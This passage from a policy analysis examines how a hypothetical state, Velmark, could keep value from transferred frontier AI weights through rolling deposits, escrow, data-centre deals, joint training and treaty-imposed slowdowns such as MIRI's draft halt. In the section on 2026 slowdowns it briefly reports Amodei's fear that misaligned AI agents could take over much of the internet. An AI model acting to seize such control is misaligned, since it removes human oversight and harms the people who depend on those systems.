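Iran's experience supports the hope that a state that accepts stored weights can, with determination, keep them working far longer than the supplier expects. But that experience is a poor guide to how the weights lose value, for three reasons. First, aircraft wear out, while Velmark can copy its files as often as it likes and replace a broken chip with any other that runs the model. Second, the F-14 aged slowly. The US Navy flew it for over thirty years, while a leading AI model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. Iran's main problem was finding parts for a fighter that still outclassed many of its opponents, whereas Velmark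 would have an intact model that others had overtaken. Third, Velmark can download a free model nearly as good as the one it lost, while Iran had no free substitute and its deals for other fighters from Libya and China had both fallen through by 1984.

The comparison would be closer if the weights were sealed and ran only on special hardware from the supplier. Velmark would then need specific parts from a hostile country, and might end up stripping some servers to repair others.

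### Trust and mutual leverage

Iran had a warehouse of parts but no way to make the United States sell it more. The Stanford memo on the June 2026 workshop addresses this weakness: "Without trust, assurances are secondary to mutual leverage." An assurance is a supplier's promise not to cut a country off. A country has leverage if it can hurt a supplier that does so. The memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, a large market and valuable local data as possible sources of leverage. Chicago Policy Review adds chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan.

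The memo itself raises two objections. A country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for minerals or energy elsewhere. Some countries also have nothing the United States particularly wants. Chicago Policy Review describes a related problem for the Netherlands and Taiwan: the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder the United States tries to build the same thing at home.

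Leicht's more basic objection in *The Moonshot* is that in June the administration had a domestic cyber security problem and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Leverage works only if officials consider what they would lose by hurting an ally, so Leicht concludes that no interdependence truly binds such an administration. He had earlier called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time, yet this one happened almost by accident.

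He still regards leverage as part of the best available strategy, and the June events don't rule that out. An ally with something to withhold might not prevent a careless order but might get it reversed sooner. There is no public evidence that any ally did so in June. The workshop's finding also deserves some caution, because the participants met during the cut-off, when nobody knew it would be short.

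Stored weights work equally well whether a cut-off is deliberate or careless, and they are most useful during short ones. In a long, deliberate cut-off, Velmark would need leverage, and a modifiable copy provides a little. Velmark could threaten to publish the weights, which would hurt the supplier while customers were still paying for that model. But publishing them would probably end Velmark's chances of receiving weights from anyone else. The threat also weakens as the model ages, and once a free model is just as good, the supplier would lose almost nothing if Velmark published the old one.

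## Commitments to deliver successor models

In a year-long cut-off, Velmark's stored copy stayed ahead of free models for only two months, because the supplier had delivered it once and owed nothing more. Under a rolling deposit, the supplier would send newer weights at set intervals, so Velmark would have a recent model whenever a cut-off came. The age of that model would depend mainly on two numbers in the agreement.

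### The interval and the delay

Suppose the supplier releases a new model every r months and delivers each one d months after its release. On delivery day, the newest model in Velmark's holding is d months old. It ages for another r months before the next one arrives, so its greatest age is r + d. Open-weight models match a frontier model about L months after its release. Velmark therefore stays ahead of them the whole time only if

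r + d ≤ L

If the sum is larger, Velmark is ahead for the first L − d months after each delivery. Until the next one arrives, it is no better off than a country that downloads its models for free. With an open-weight lag of 4 months and a frontier that rises by 1.25 points a month, four possible schedules compare as follows:

| Interval r (months) | Delay d (months) | Age of the newest model (months) | Time ahead of open models | Average lead (points) |
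|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 to 9 | 1 month in 6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 to 6 | 1 month in 3 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 to 7 | 3 months in 6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 to 4 | Always | 1.9 |

Halving the interval doubles the average lead, but cutting the delay from three months to one multiplies it by nine. Velmark should therefore bargain hardest over the delay.

The largest of these leads is under two points, but the deposits would be much more valuable if open releases stopped. Under the arrangement in the last row of the table, Velmark would be 15 to 19 points ahead of the best free model a year after they stopped, because the models it held would have kept improving. A single transfer made before the stop would leave it at most 5 points ahead.

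The table assumes that new models appear on the same schedule as the deposits, but developers release models irregularly. Suppose the agreement sets a delivery every three months and covers only models that have been on sale for at least a month. If the supplier releases a model every two months, the newest one may be a few days short of the one-month requirement on a delivery date. Velmark would then get the previous model, which could be almost three months old on arrival and almost six by the next delivery.

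Velmark could avoid this by tying deliveries to releases, for example by requiring each model's weights within a month of its launch. The supplier might then dispute what counts as a new model, or offer its best one only to selected customers, as Anthropic did for security reasons with Mythos Preview. The agreement would need to treat limited releases as launches and set a minimum improvement in score that triggers a delivery.

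### Late, weaker or missing deliveries

A supplier has the most to lose from handing over weights in the first months after release. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht says the leading American companies base their revenue on selling exclusive frontier models. A supplier that wanted to delay could say that its safety checks were taking longer than planned, and sometimes this would be true. Velmark couldn't easily tell when it was, so it would do better with a penalty that applies whatever the reason. Because a supplier could just pay a small fine and deliver late, Velmark could instead suspend one of its own duties under the agreement until the overdue weights arrived.

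Delivering a weaker version has the same effect as an extra delay. If the delivered model falls short of the frontier by as much as the frontier gains in m months, the condition becomes

r + d + m ≤ L

A version 2.5 points weaker than the world's best model has an m of 2. On the schedule in the last row of the table, Velmark would then be ahead for one month in three instead of always. The same is true if the supplier is honest but another company has the better model.

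While its hosted access lasts, Velmark can check a delivery by giving the same private problems to the delivered copy and the hosted model, with the same tools and reasoning effort. On the invented slope used earlier for tax letters and grid software, a model that solves half of a set of problems would solve about 38% after losing 2.5 points. Velmark could probably detect that drop with a few hundred problems of the right difficulty, but not with problems that both versions nearly always solve.

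A supplier can also stop delivering altogether. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how OpenAI did this to a commercial customer, the programming tool Cursor, after SpaceX bought it in August 2026. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and proposed to end access on 12 November, but the notice didn't cover future models, including Astra. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk had acknowledged in court that his company xAI used OpenAI's models to generate training data. Cursor could cope because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, but a state with one supplier would be much more exposed.

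A government can end the deliveries even if the company wants to continue, because each one would be a new export. A treaty could include a standing licence for the whole series, but the government that granted the licence might later revoke it.

Velmark can best protect itself by making each of its concessions conditional on the delivery of a successor model. This reduces the hold-up problem, but only until Velmark has no concessions left to make.

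If the series ends at a random moment, the schedule with a three-month interval and a one-month delay leaves Velmark with a model between one and four months old. That model stays ahead of free ones for another month and a half on average, and would have about an 80% chance of staying ahead throughout an 18-day cut-off like the one in June 2026. A model delivered once had a one-in-nine chance of being ahead even at the start of a cut-off. Rolling deposits are therefore a much more dependable way to get through a short cut-off, but they do little for a country that faces a year without its supplier.

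### Source-code escrow and stale deposits

Software buyers have long protected themselves against a similar danger with source-code escrow. The seller deposits the program's source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the buyer if the seller goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The deposit becomes outdated if the seller updates the product but not the deposited copy. The buyer may discover this only after the release, when the seller is no longer available to help.

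A recent deposit can also be useless if the seller left out a library, a tool or the instructions for building the program. Escrow agents that sell tests of deposits say most deposits they examine are incomplete. But these agents profit from the warning, and buyers may be more likely to pay for a test when they already suspect a problem, so the claim doesn't show how often deposits in general are incomplete.

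Model weights could fail in the same way. The model might load and answer questions but arrive without the harness it needs to perform at its best. An agent could test for this by loading each delivery on a clean machine, using only the deposited material, and comparing its scores with those of the hosted model. Testing a trillion-parameter model would take one or two servers.

Escrow could also make a supplier more willing to deliver early. The encrypted weights could be stored in Velmark while an agent in a third country held the key and released it only after a cut-off. The supplier could then deposit a model on its release day and lose nothing in ordinary times. The agent's location would matter a great deal, because an agent in the supplier's own country could receive the same government order as the supplier.

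Microsoft made a related promise in April 2025, when European governments were worried about their dependence on American cloud services. It said it would store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give its European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced Microsoft to suspend its services. The announcement set no interval for updating the copies. Partners that used a year-old copy would lack a year of security fixes and would have to run the platform without Microsoft's engineers.

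### Two promises to publish weights

Companies sometimes promise to publish a model's weights later. These promises show how developers treat a delivery promise that nobody can enforce, although published weights give no state an exclusive advantage, since everyone can download them.

In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which the company called its best model of 2024, according to Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* quotes Musk saying that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", or around February 2026. That month, somebody asked him on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". He had only repeated his pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) says his answer fulfilled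 it.

xAI seems to have missed its deadline for releasing Grok 3's weights. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, which summarises a Reddit discussion, still described them as unpublished about a year after the promise. The source is weak, but many people would have noticed a release. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so even an on-time release of the weights would have come 12 months later, three times the open-weight lag.

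Meta kept its promise to release a larger open-weight model. In August 2026 it published a small model, Muse Glimmer, and Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported that a much larger one was on the way. Meta released its weights on 15 October, about nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model a new name, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers.

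The open version of Muse Spark differs slightly from the hosted one. Meta gave it extra safety training because people can download it, and checked it against its own risk framework before release. The licence lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. A state that received weights on such terms would have to test whether the extra training had made the model worse at the state's own work. It would also have to accept that the supplier could withhold any model that failed the supplier's own test.

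One kept promise and one apparently broken one are too few to show how reliable such promises are. Meta also had a commercial reason to keep its promise, because publishing the weights let it claim to have the most capable open-weight model in the United States. A supplier would get no such publicity from a confidential delivery to Velmark.

### Data centres in return for equal access

A supplier has a better reason to keep providing new models if it continually needs something from the recipient. Leicht suggests offering data centres, because the leading AI companies are short of computing power for inference. A country would host a large data centre, and in return the company would guarantee it the same models its American customers get. Velmark would then get each new model on the day it went on sale in the United States. But this is hosted access, so Velmark would have no copy of the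 model if access were cut off.

Leicht thinks a gigawatt of capacity built within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal. That is over a hundred times the nine megawatts Velmark's own chat service would need at its busiest hour. He expects large cloud companies could pay for construction. Velmark would have to supply the site and electricity, relax some rules to speed up the work, and deal with the neighbours.

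In a June 2026 interview, Leicht said he knew of no country with such a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates had struggled just to get permission to import the chips. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States included data centres, but American negotiators later brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI went back on its part of the plan, citing copyright and energy prices.

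Leicht therefore prefers contracts with companies to deals with Washington. A company that relies on a foreign data centre has a reason to lobby its own government for an exemption. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, objected that a company can do nothing if the government orders it to stop. Leicht replied that the June order had shut down Fable 5 for Americans too, so it hadn't broken a promise of equal access.

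Events after the interview support Leicht's reply for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before any foreign partner did. Leicht had said that access to models like Mythos 5 would depend mostly on shared security standards, including limits on ties to China, and that data centres would help only a little. Velmark's cyber agency, which needs the newest model most, would therefore get the least from a deal based on data centres.

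Velmark could combine the data centre with a rolling deposit. To serve customers from a site in Velmark, the supplier would have to load each new model there anyway. If a neutral agent held a key to that copy, the delay d would be close to zero. The supplier might object that Velmark could seize the machines and try to extract the weights, and might run only its older models there.

### Building the successors jointly

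States could also train successor models together, so that no outside supplier could stop the deliveries. Under the plan in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, members would share the cost of training, and each would run the finished model on its own machines. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue in *Access is Not Safety* that such a partnership would guarantee its members access to its models and give them influence over how it trained and tested them. A deposit of somebody else's weights can't give them that influence.

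The cost is very uncertain. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the world's leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They projected that the leading chip cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. On their figures, buying a leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40 billion. Leicht guesses that a project able to reach the frontier would need $500 billion over four years and about 3 million NVIDIA Blackwell chips.

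Part of the difference is that Leicht is describing a complete frontier company with highly paid staff. Abecassis and colleagues also say that staying competitive takes much more than one training run, but their projections now look too low. At $5.7 billion, a cluster with as many chips as Colossus 2 (550,000) would cost about $10,000 per chip, far below the price of a current accelerator.

Suppose Velmark joined the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and they split Leicht's $500 billion by population. Velmark's share would be about $6 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. That is more than six times the cost of renting enough servers to run its national chat service at the busiest hour. Velmark would still have to pay for those servers as well.

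The Oxford memo is more hopeful than Leicht about what these countries already have. It counts on five planned European sites with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which together would have about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's estimate. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's working AI computing power at roughly a tenth of America's and expect a large gap until at least 2030. Newer methods let data centres in different countries share a training run, but nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the largest models. The memo also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of them left for American companies, and the project would have to persuade them to return.

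The United States could obstruct the project by refusing to sell it chips or the AI coding tools that frontier developers now rely on. In 80,000 Hours' interview, Leicht answers that the members could use their control over chipmaking equipment and memory to bargain for chips. He also thinks the US government might not take the project seriously until the chips had arrived, which seems optimistic for a $500 billion purchase. Belfield's alternative, an allied project led by the United States, would make the chips easier to get but would leave the members dependent on the government whose orders worried them.

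Washington could also persuade individual members to leave. Leicht's example is an offer to Britain of large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He recommends that members hand over most of their money and other resources at the start, with no way to withdraw them. Each member would then be in much the same position as the parts maker that has already built its factory, because the other members could make new demands.

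To stay ahead of free models, a joint project must also satisfy r + d + m ≤ L. Its members could receive each model immediately, so d would be zero, but m would be the number of months the project trailed the frontier. With a new model every three months, it could trail by at most one month. If it trailed by four, its models would never be better than the free ones. Leicht similarly objects that a permanent follower would spend almost as much as the leaders and never have a lead to sell. A cheaper follower could learn from the leaders' models, but only while it had access to them.

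Abecassis and colleagues reply that states can't count on free models. Security agencies may press developers to stop publishing weights as the models become more dangerous, and some licences already forbid most military uses. If open releases stopped, a project that stayed four months behind the frontier would soon be well ahead of anything its members could download.

Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. He would try trading data centres for access first and turn to joint development if Washington blocked those deals. But according to Reed's summary of the interview, he expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a coalition that waited for one to open before judging the deal would have to pay $300 billion to $400 billion more.

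## How a slower frontier would change the value of the transfer

The earlier calculations took the frontier's pace, about 15 ECI points a year, as given. States might sign an AI agreement for the very purpose of slowing it, and the agreement's own terms would then help decide how fast the promised weights fall behind. If the frontier rises by g points a year, a gap of G points takes this long to open:

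G ÷ g years

If the frontier advances 15 points a year, Velmark's weights are 15 points behind after one year, whereas at 5 points a year that takes three years. If the agreement halts the frontier, Velmark's model will still match the best in the world when its first set of chips wears out.

### The halt drafted at MIRI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty of fifteen articles for such a halt. They want to keep anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity until researchers know how to make one safe, which the team thinks could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and check each other's compliance.

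The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

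Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as many operations to train as the upper limit allows, and Grok 4 about 500 times as many. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly as a buffer, because better methods get more capability out of the same computation.

For the same reason, they would ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would also cover methods for training across many separate sites and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

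Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could confirm that nobody was using it for banned training. The H200s in Velmark's cyber agency each count as roughly one H100, so its 32 chips and 32 spares would be well over the limit. Foreign inspectors would have grounds to enter the room where Velmark looks for weaknesses in its own power grid, although the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.

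Members could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues reason that no treaty could stop people from running the many weights that are already public, but it could stop large-scale retraining. This would affect Velmark's plans to keep its weights current. The 10-billion-token update of Mistral Large 4 described earlier would need no approval, but the trillion-token one would take three times the permitted maximum. The largest legal update would be about 320 billion tokens per run.

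The draft presumes approval for chip sales between members and refusal for sales to non-members. But under Article XIII, members gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it, so the transfer of a model to Velmark would have to be a separate promise.

The longer governments wait to sign an agreement, the more likely it is that the best model on the day of signing, the one Velmark wants, will be one that members will not be allowed to run freely. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that using existing models did not obviously seem enough to bring superintelligence much closer. Once models can do that, they write, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. A year later Anthropic reported that Claude was leading a quarter of its AI research work.

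### Free models and a stopped frontier

A halt keeps the frontier gap at zero, but it may not prolong exclusive value, the lead that transferred weights have over the best free model. Suppose Velmark receives the world's best model on the day the halt begins, when open-weight models are four months behind. If open-weight developers are allowed to continue, they spend the next four months making the progress that the leaders made before the halt. They then match Velmark's weights on the same date as they would have without any agreement.

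If the agreement also stops open releases on the first day, the free models stay where they are. Velmark keeps its initial lead of 5 points for as long as the agreement holds. The table compares the possibilities:

| Terms of the agreement | Frontier gap after one year | Frontier gap after three years | Exclusive value on day one | Exclusive value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 15 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
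| Frontier slowed to 5 points a year | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Frontier halted | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Frontier slowed, open releases stopped | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Frontier halted, open releases stopped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

On the invented slope used earlier, five points is the difference between solving 50% of a set of problems and solving 73%. In the last row, the stored model would also beat free ones no matter when a cut-off came. Velmark would lose no capability, because its supplier would have nothing newer to withhold. Kestria, with no stored copy, would drop 5 points.

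However, Velmark is no better off in the last row than in the third, because it runs the same model in both. The guarantee gains value because everyone outside it is worse off, which gives them a stronger reason to join.

The lead also depends on whether the halt or the ban on open releases comes first. If open releases stopped a year before the transfer and the halt began on the day of the transfer, the transferred model's 20-point lead over free models would become permanent. If the halt came a year before the ban, the lead would be zero, because the free models would already have caught up.

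Once the frontier has been rising at the slower rate of 5 points a year for some time, a four-month lag amounts to only 1.7 points. Weights delivered after that stay close to the frontier for longer, but they are hardly better than what Velmark could download.

MIRI's draft falls between the two kinds of halt. None of its fifteen articles bans the release of weights outright, but its training limit applies to open and closed developers alike. An open developer could no longer legally train with as much computation as Kimi K2.5 used, even if it needed that much to catch up. Free models would therefore stay roughly where they were, unless a company with a better model decided to publish it. If that model matched Velmark's, its release would immediately end the value of exclusive access.

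Suppliers would probably guard their weights more closely under a halt, because a model they handed over might be the last they could sell for a decade, rather than one they would soon replace. A recipient that misused it would also hold a dangerous tool that never went out of date. MIRI's withdrawal rule would reassure suppliers a little, since a member must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable every chip cluster above the limit before it leaves. Velmark could leave with the weights, but the 16 chips it could keep would run only one copy of a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

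### What would still wear the transfer down

Secret training is the most obvious danger, and much of MIRI's draft deals with it. States would search for undeclared chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Members could request surprise inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours.

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 probably without much trouble, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. By their estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 would pass it in 12 days. That would break the treaty but wouldn't threaten Velmark's position much, because the same cluster would need about 16 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. A cluster of 10,000 would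 need a year and a half. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips is plausible.

Better training methods could do the same damage with fewer chips, which the research ban is meant to prevent. If the ban failed completely and the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, as the draft assumes, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match Grok 4's capability after 5.7 years. At the 16- to 60-fold rate that Scher himself estimated elsewhere, this would take between one and a half and a little over two years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

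Some gains would be legal. A medical model trained under one of the draft's exceptions might overtake Velmark's general model in clinical use while general frontier models did not improve.

The ban would mostly not cover scaffolding, the tools and instructions around a model, because the draft's definition of restricted training methods leaves out techniques such as prompting that don't change the weights. However, the commentary on the research ban mentions advances in inference algorithms, so it is unclear where the line falls. The coalition's technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much stronger, and could respond by tightening the training limits. If everybody were stuck with the same generation of models, companies would presumably put their effort into scaffolds. Velmark could copy only the ones they published, and missing the rest could matter because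 a good scaffold can improve a model a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

MIRI's draft makes more allowance for ageing chips than an ordinary supplier would. It allows the two leading powers to cap yearly chip production, but any cap should leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly. If 9% of the 6,800 H200s in Velmark's national chat service failed each year, the service would need about 600 replacements annually. The ban on better designs would also stop rivals from buying chips that are several times faster than Velmark's. However, members may not salvage parts from broken chips without permission, so Velmark could not freely strip some servers to repair others.

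Growing demand may be harder to handle than breakdowns. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, which is encouraging for the owner of a frozen model. But it also says the benefits depend on building more data centres. "Modest expansion" may not be enough if a country's use of AI doubles every year.

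### The slowdowns proposed in 2026

No government has agreed to anything like a halt, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one doesn't exist. The slowdowns under discussion in late 2026 are much milder.

In September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, without asking anyone to stop training. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, links to a July 2026 open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, they could use the time to make the models much safer.

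Converting his figure into index points requires assuming how far away the critical level is. Suppose it is 15 points away, or one year at the present pace. One extra year would slow progress to 7.5 points a year, and two extra years would slow it to 5. Velmark's weights would still fall 15 points behind, but over two or three years instead of one.

A slowdown might also affect only what companies release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. In that case the best publicly released models would stop improving much, and Velmark's weights would appear to hold their value while the supplier's private models moved further ahead. That gap would be acceptable for a tax office, but not for a cyber agency whose opponents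 might have access to the private models.

Amodei proposes to address the problem of checking by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not given evaluators all the access this implies, partly to protect trade secrets.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation instead. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

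Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built at the AI Futures Project, a research group. The longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks if it applied throughout. These are medians of very wide ranges. At 1.25 points a month, two months is worth 2.5 points to Velmark and two weeks about 0.6. (In a period when AI was accelerating its own development, each month would be worth more.)

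Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. If the frontier slowed in the same proportion, its growth on the index would fall from 15 points a year to about 14. A negotiator for Velmark should plan for weights to become obsolete almost as fast as before until a government imposes a larger slowdown.

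### Locked into second place

A country that is behind has a reason to distrust any slowdown, because it may preserve the leaders' advantage. China's state-run Global Times made this objection to Amodei's September essay, calling his plan an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The objection has some basis, because Amodei wrote that the United States could pace development without losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed measures including tighter chip controls on China and action against unauthorised distillation, which followers use to catch up.

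MIRI's draft would stop the leaders too, which is the usual reply to this concern, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. But stopping everyone at once would also preserve the gaps that existed that day. Before the halt, a country relying on free models could expect to reach the leaders' current level within four to six months. Under MIRI's training limit, it might stay 5 to 8 points below that level for decades.

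A transfer of existing weights answers this part of the objection well. Velmark would have the leaders' best model on its own machines, so it would be level with them on the day of the halt and would stay level without successor models. The promise would have to cover models the supplier had trained but not released. Otherwise Velmark would receive the best public model while the supplier kept a better one.

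The leaders would still have far more chips, so they could spend more computation on each task with the same weights. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026, would deal with inequality differently, by delaying superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China would pause new models in 2029 while existing ones kept running, and later spread computing power to other countries. Velmark would gain a good deal from that computing power, but a guarantee of weights would add little, since comparable models would soon be available from many companies.

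Velmark would also have little say in when a halt ended. In MIRI's draft, the council that can amend the treaty starts with only two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. Other parties to the treaty can make recommendations, but the council can ignore them. Once the council lifted the limits, the frontier would advance again and Velmark's weights would start to fall behind, as they do now. The draft suggests that a jointly monitored development project might come before the limits are lifted. Velmark would do well to negotiate access to that project's models before the halt begins, while the leaders still need its signature.
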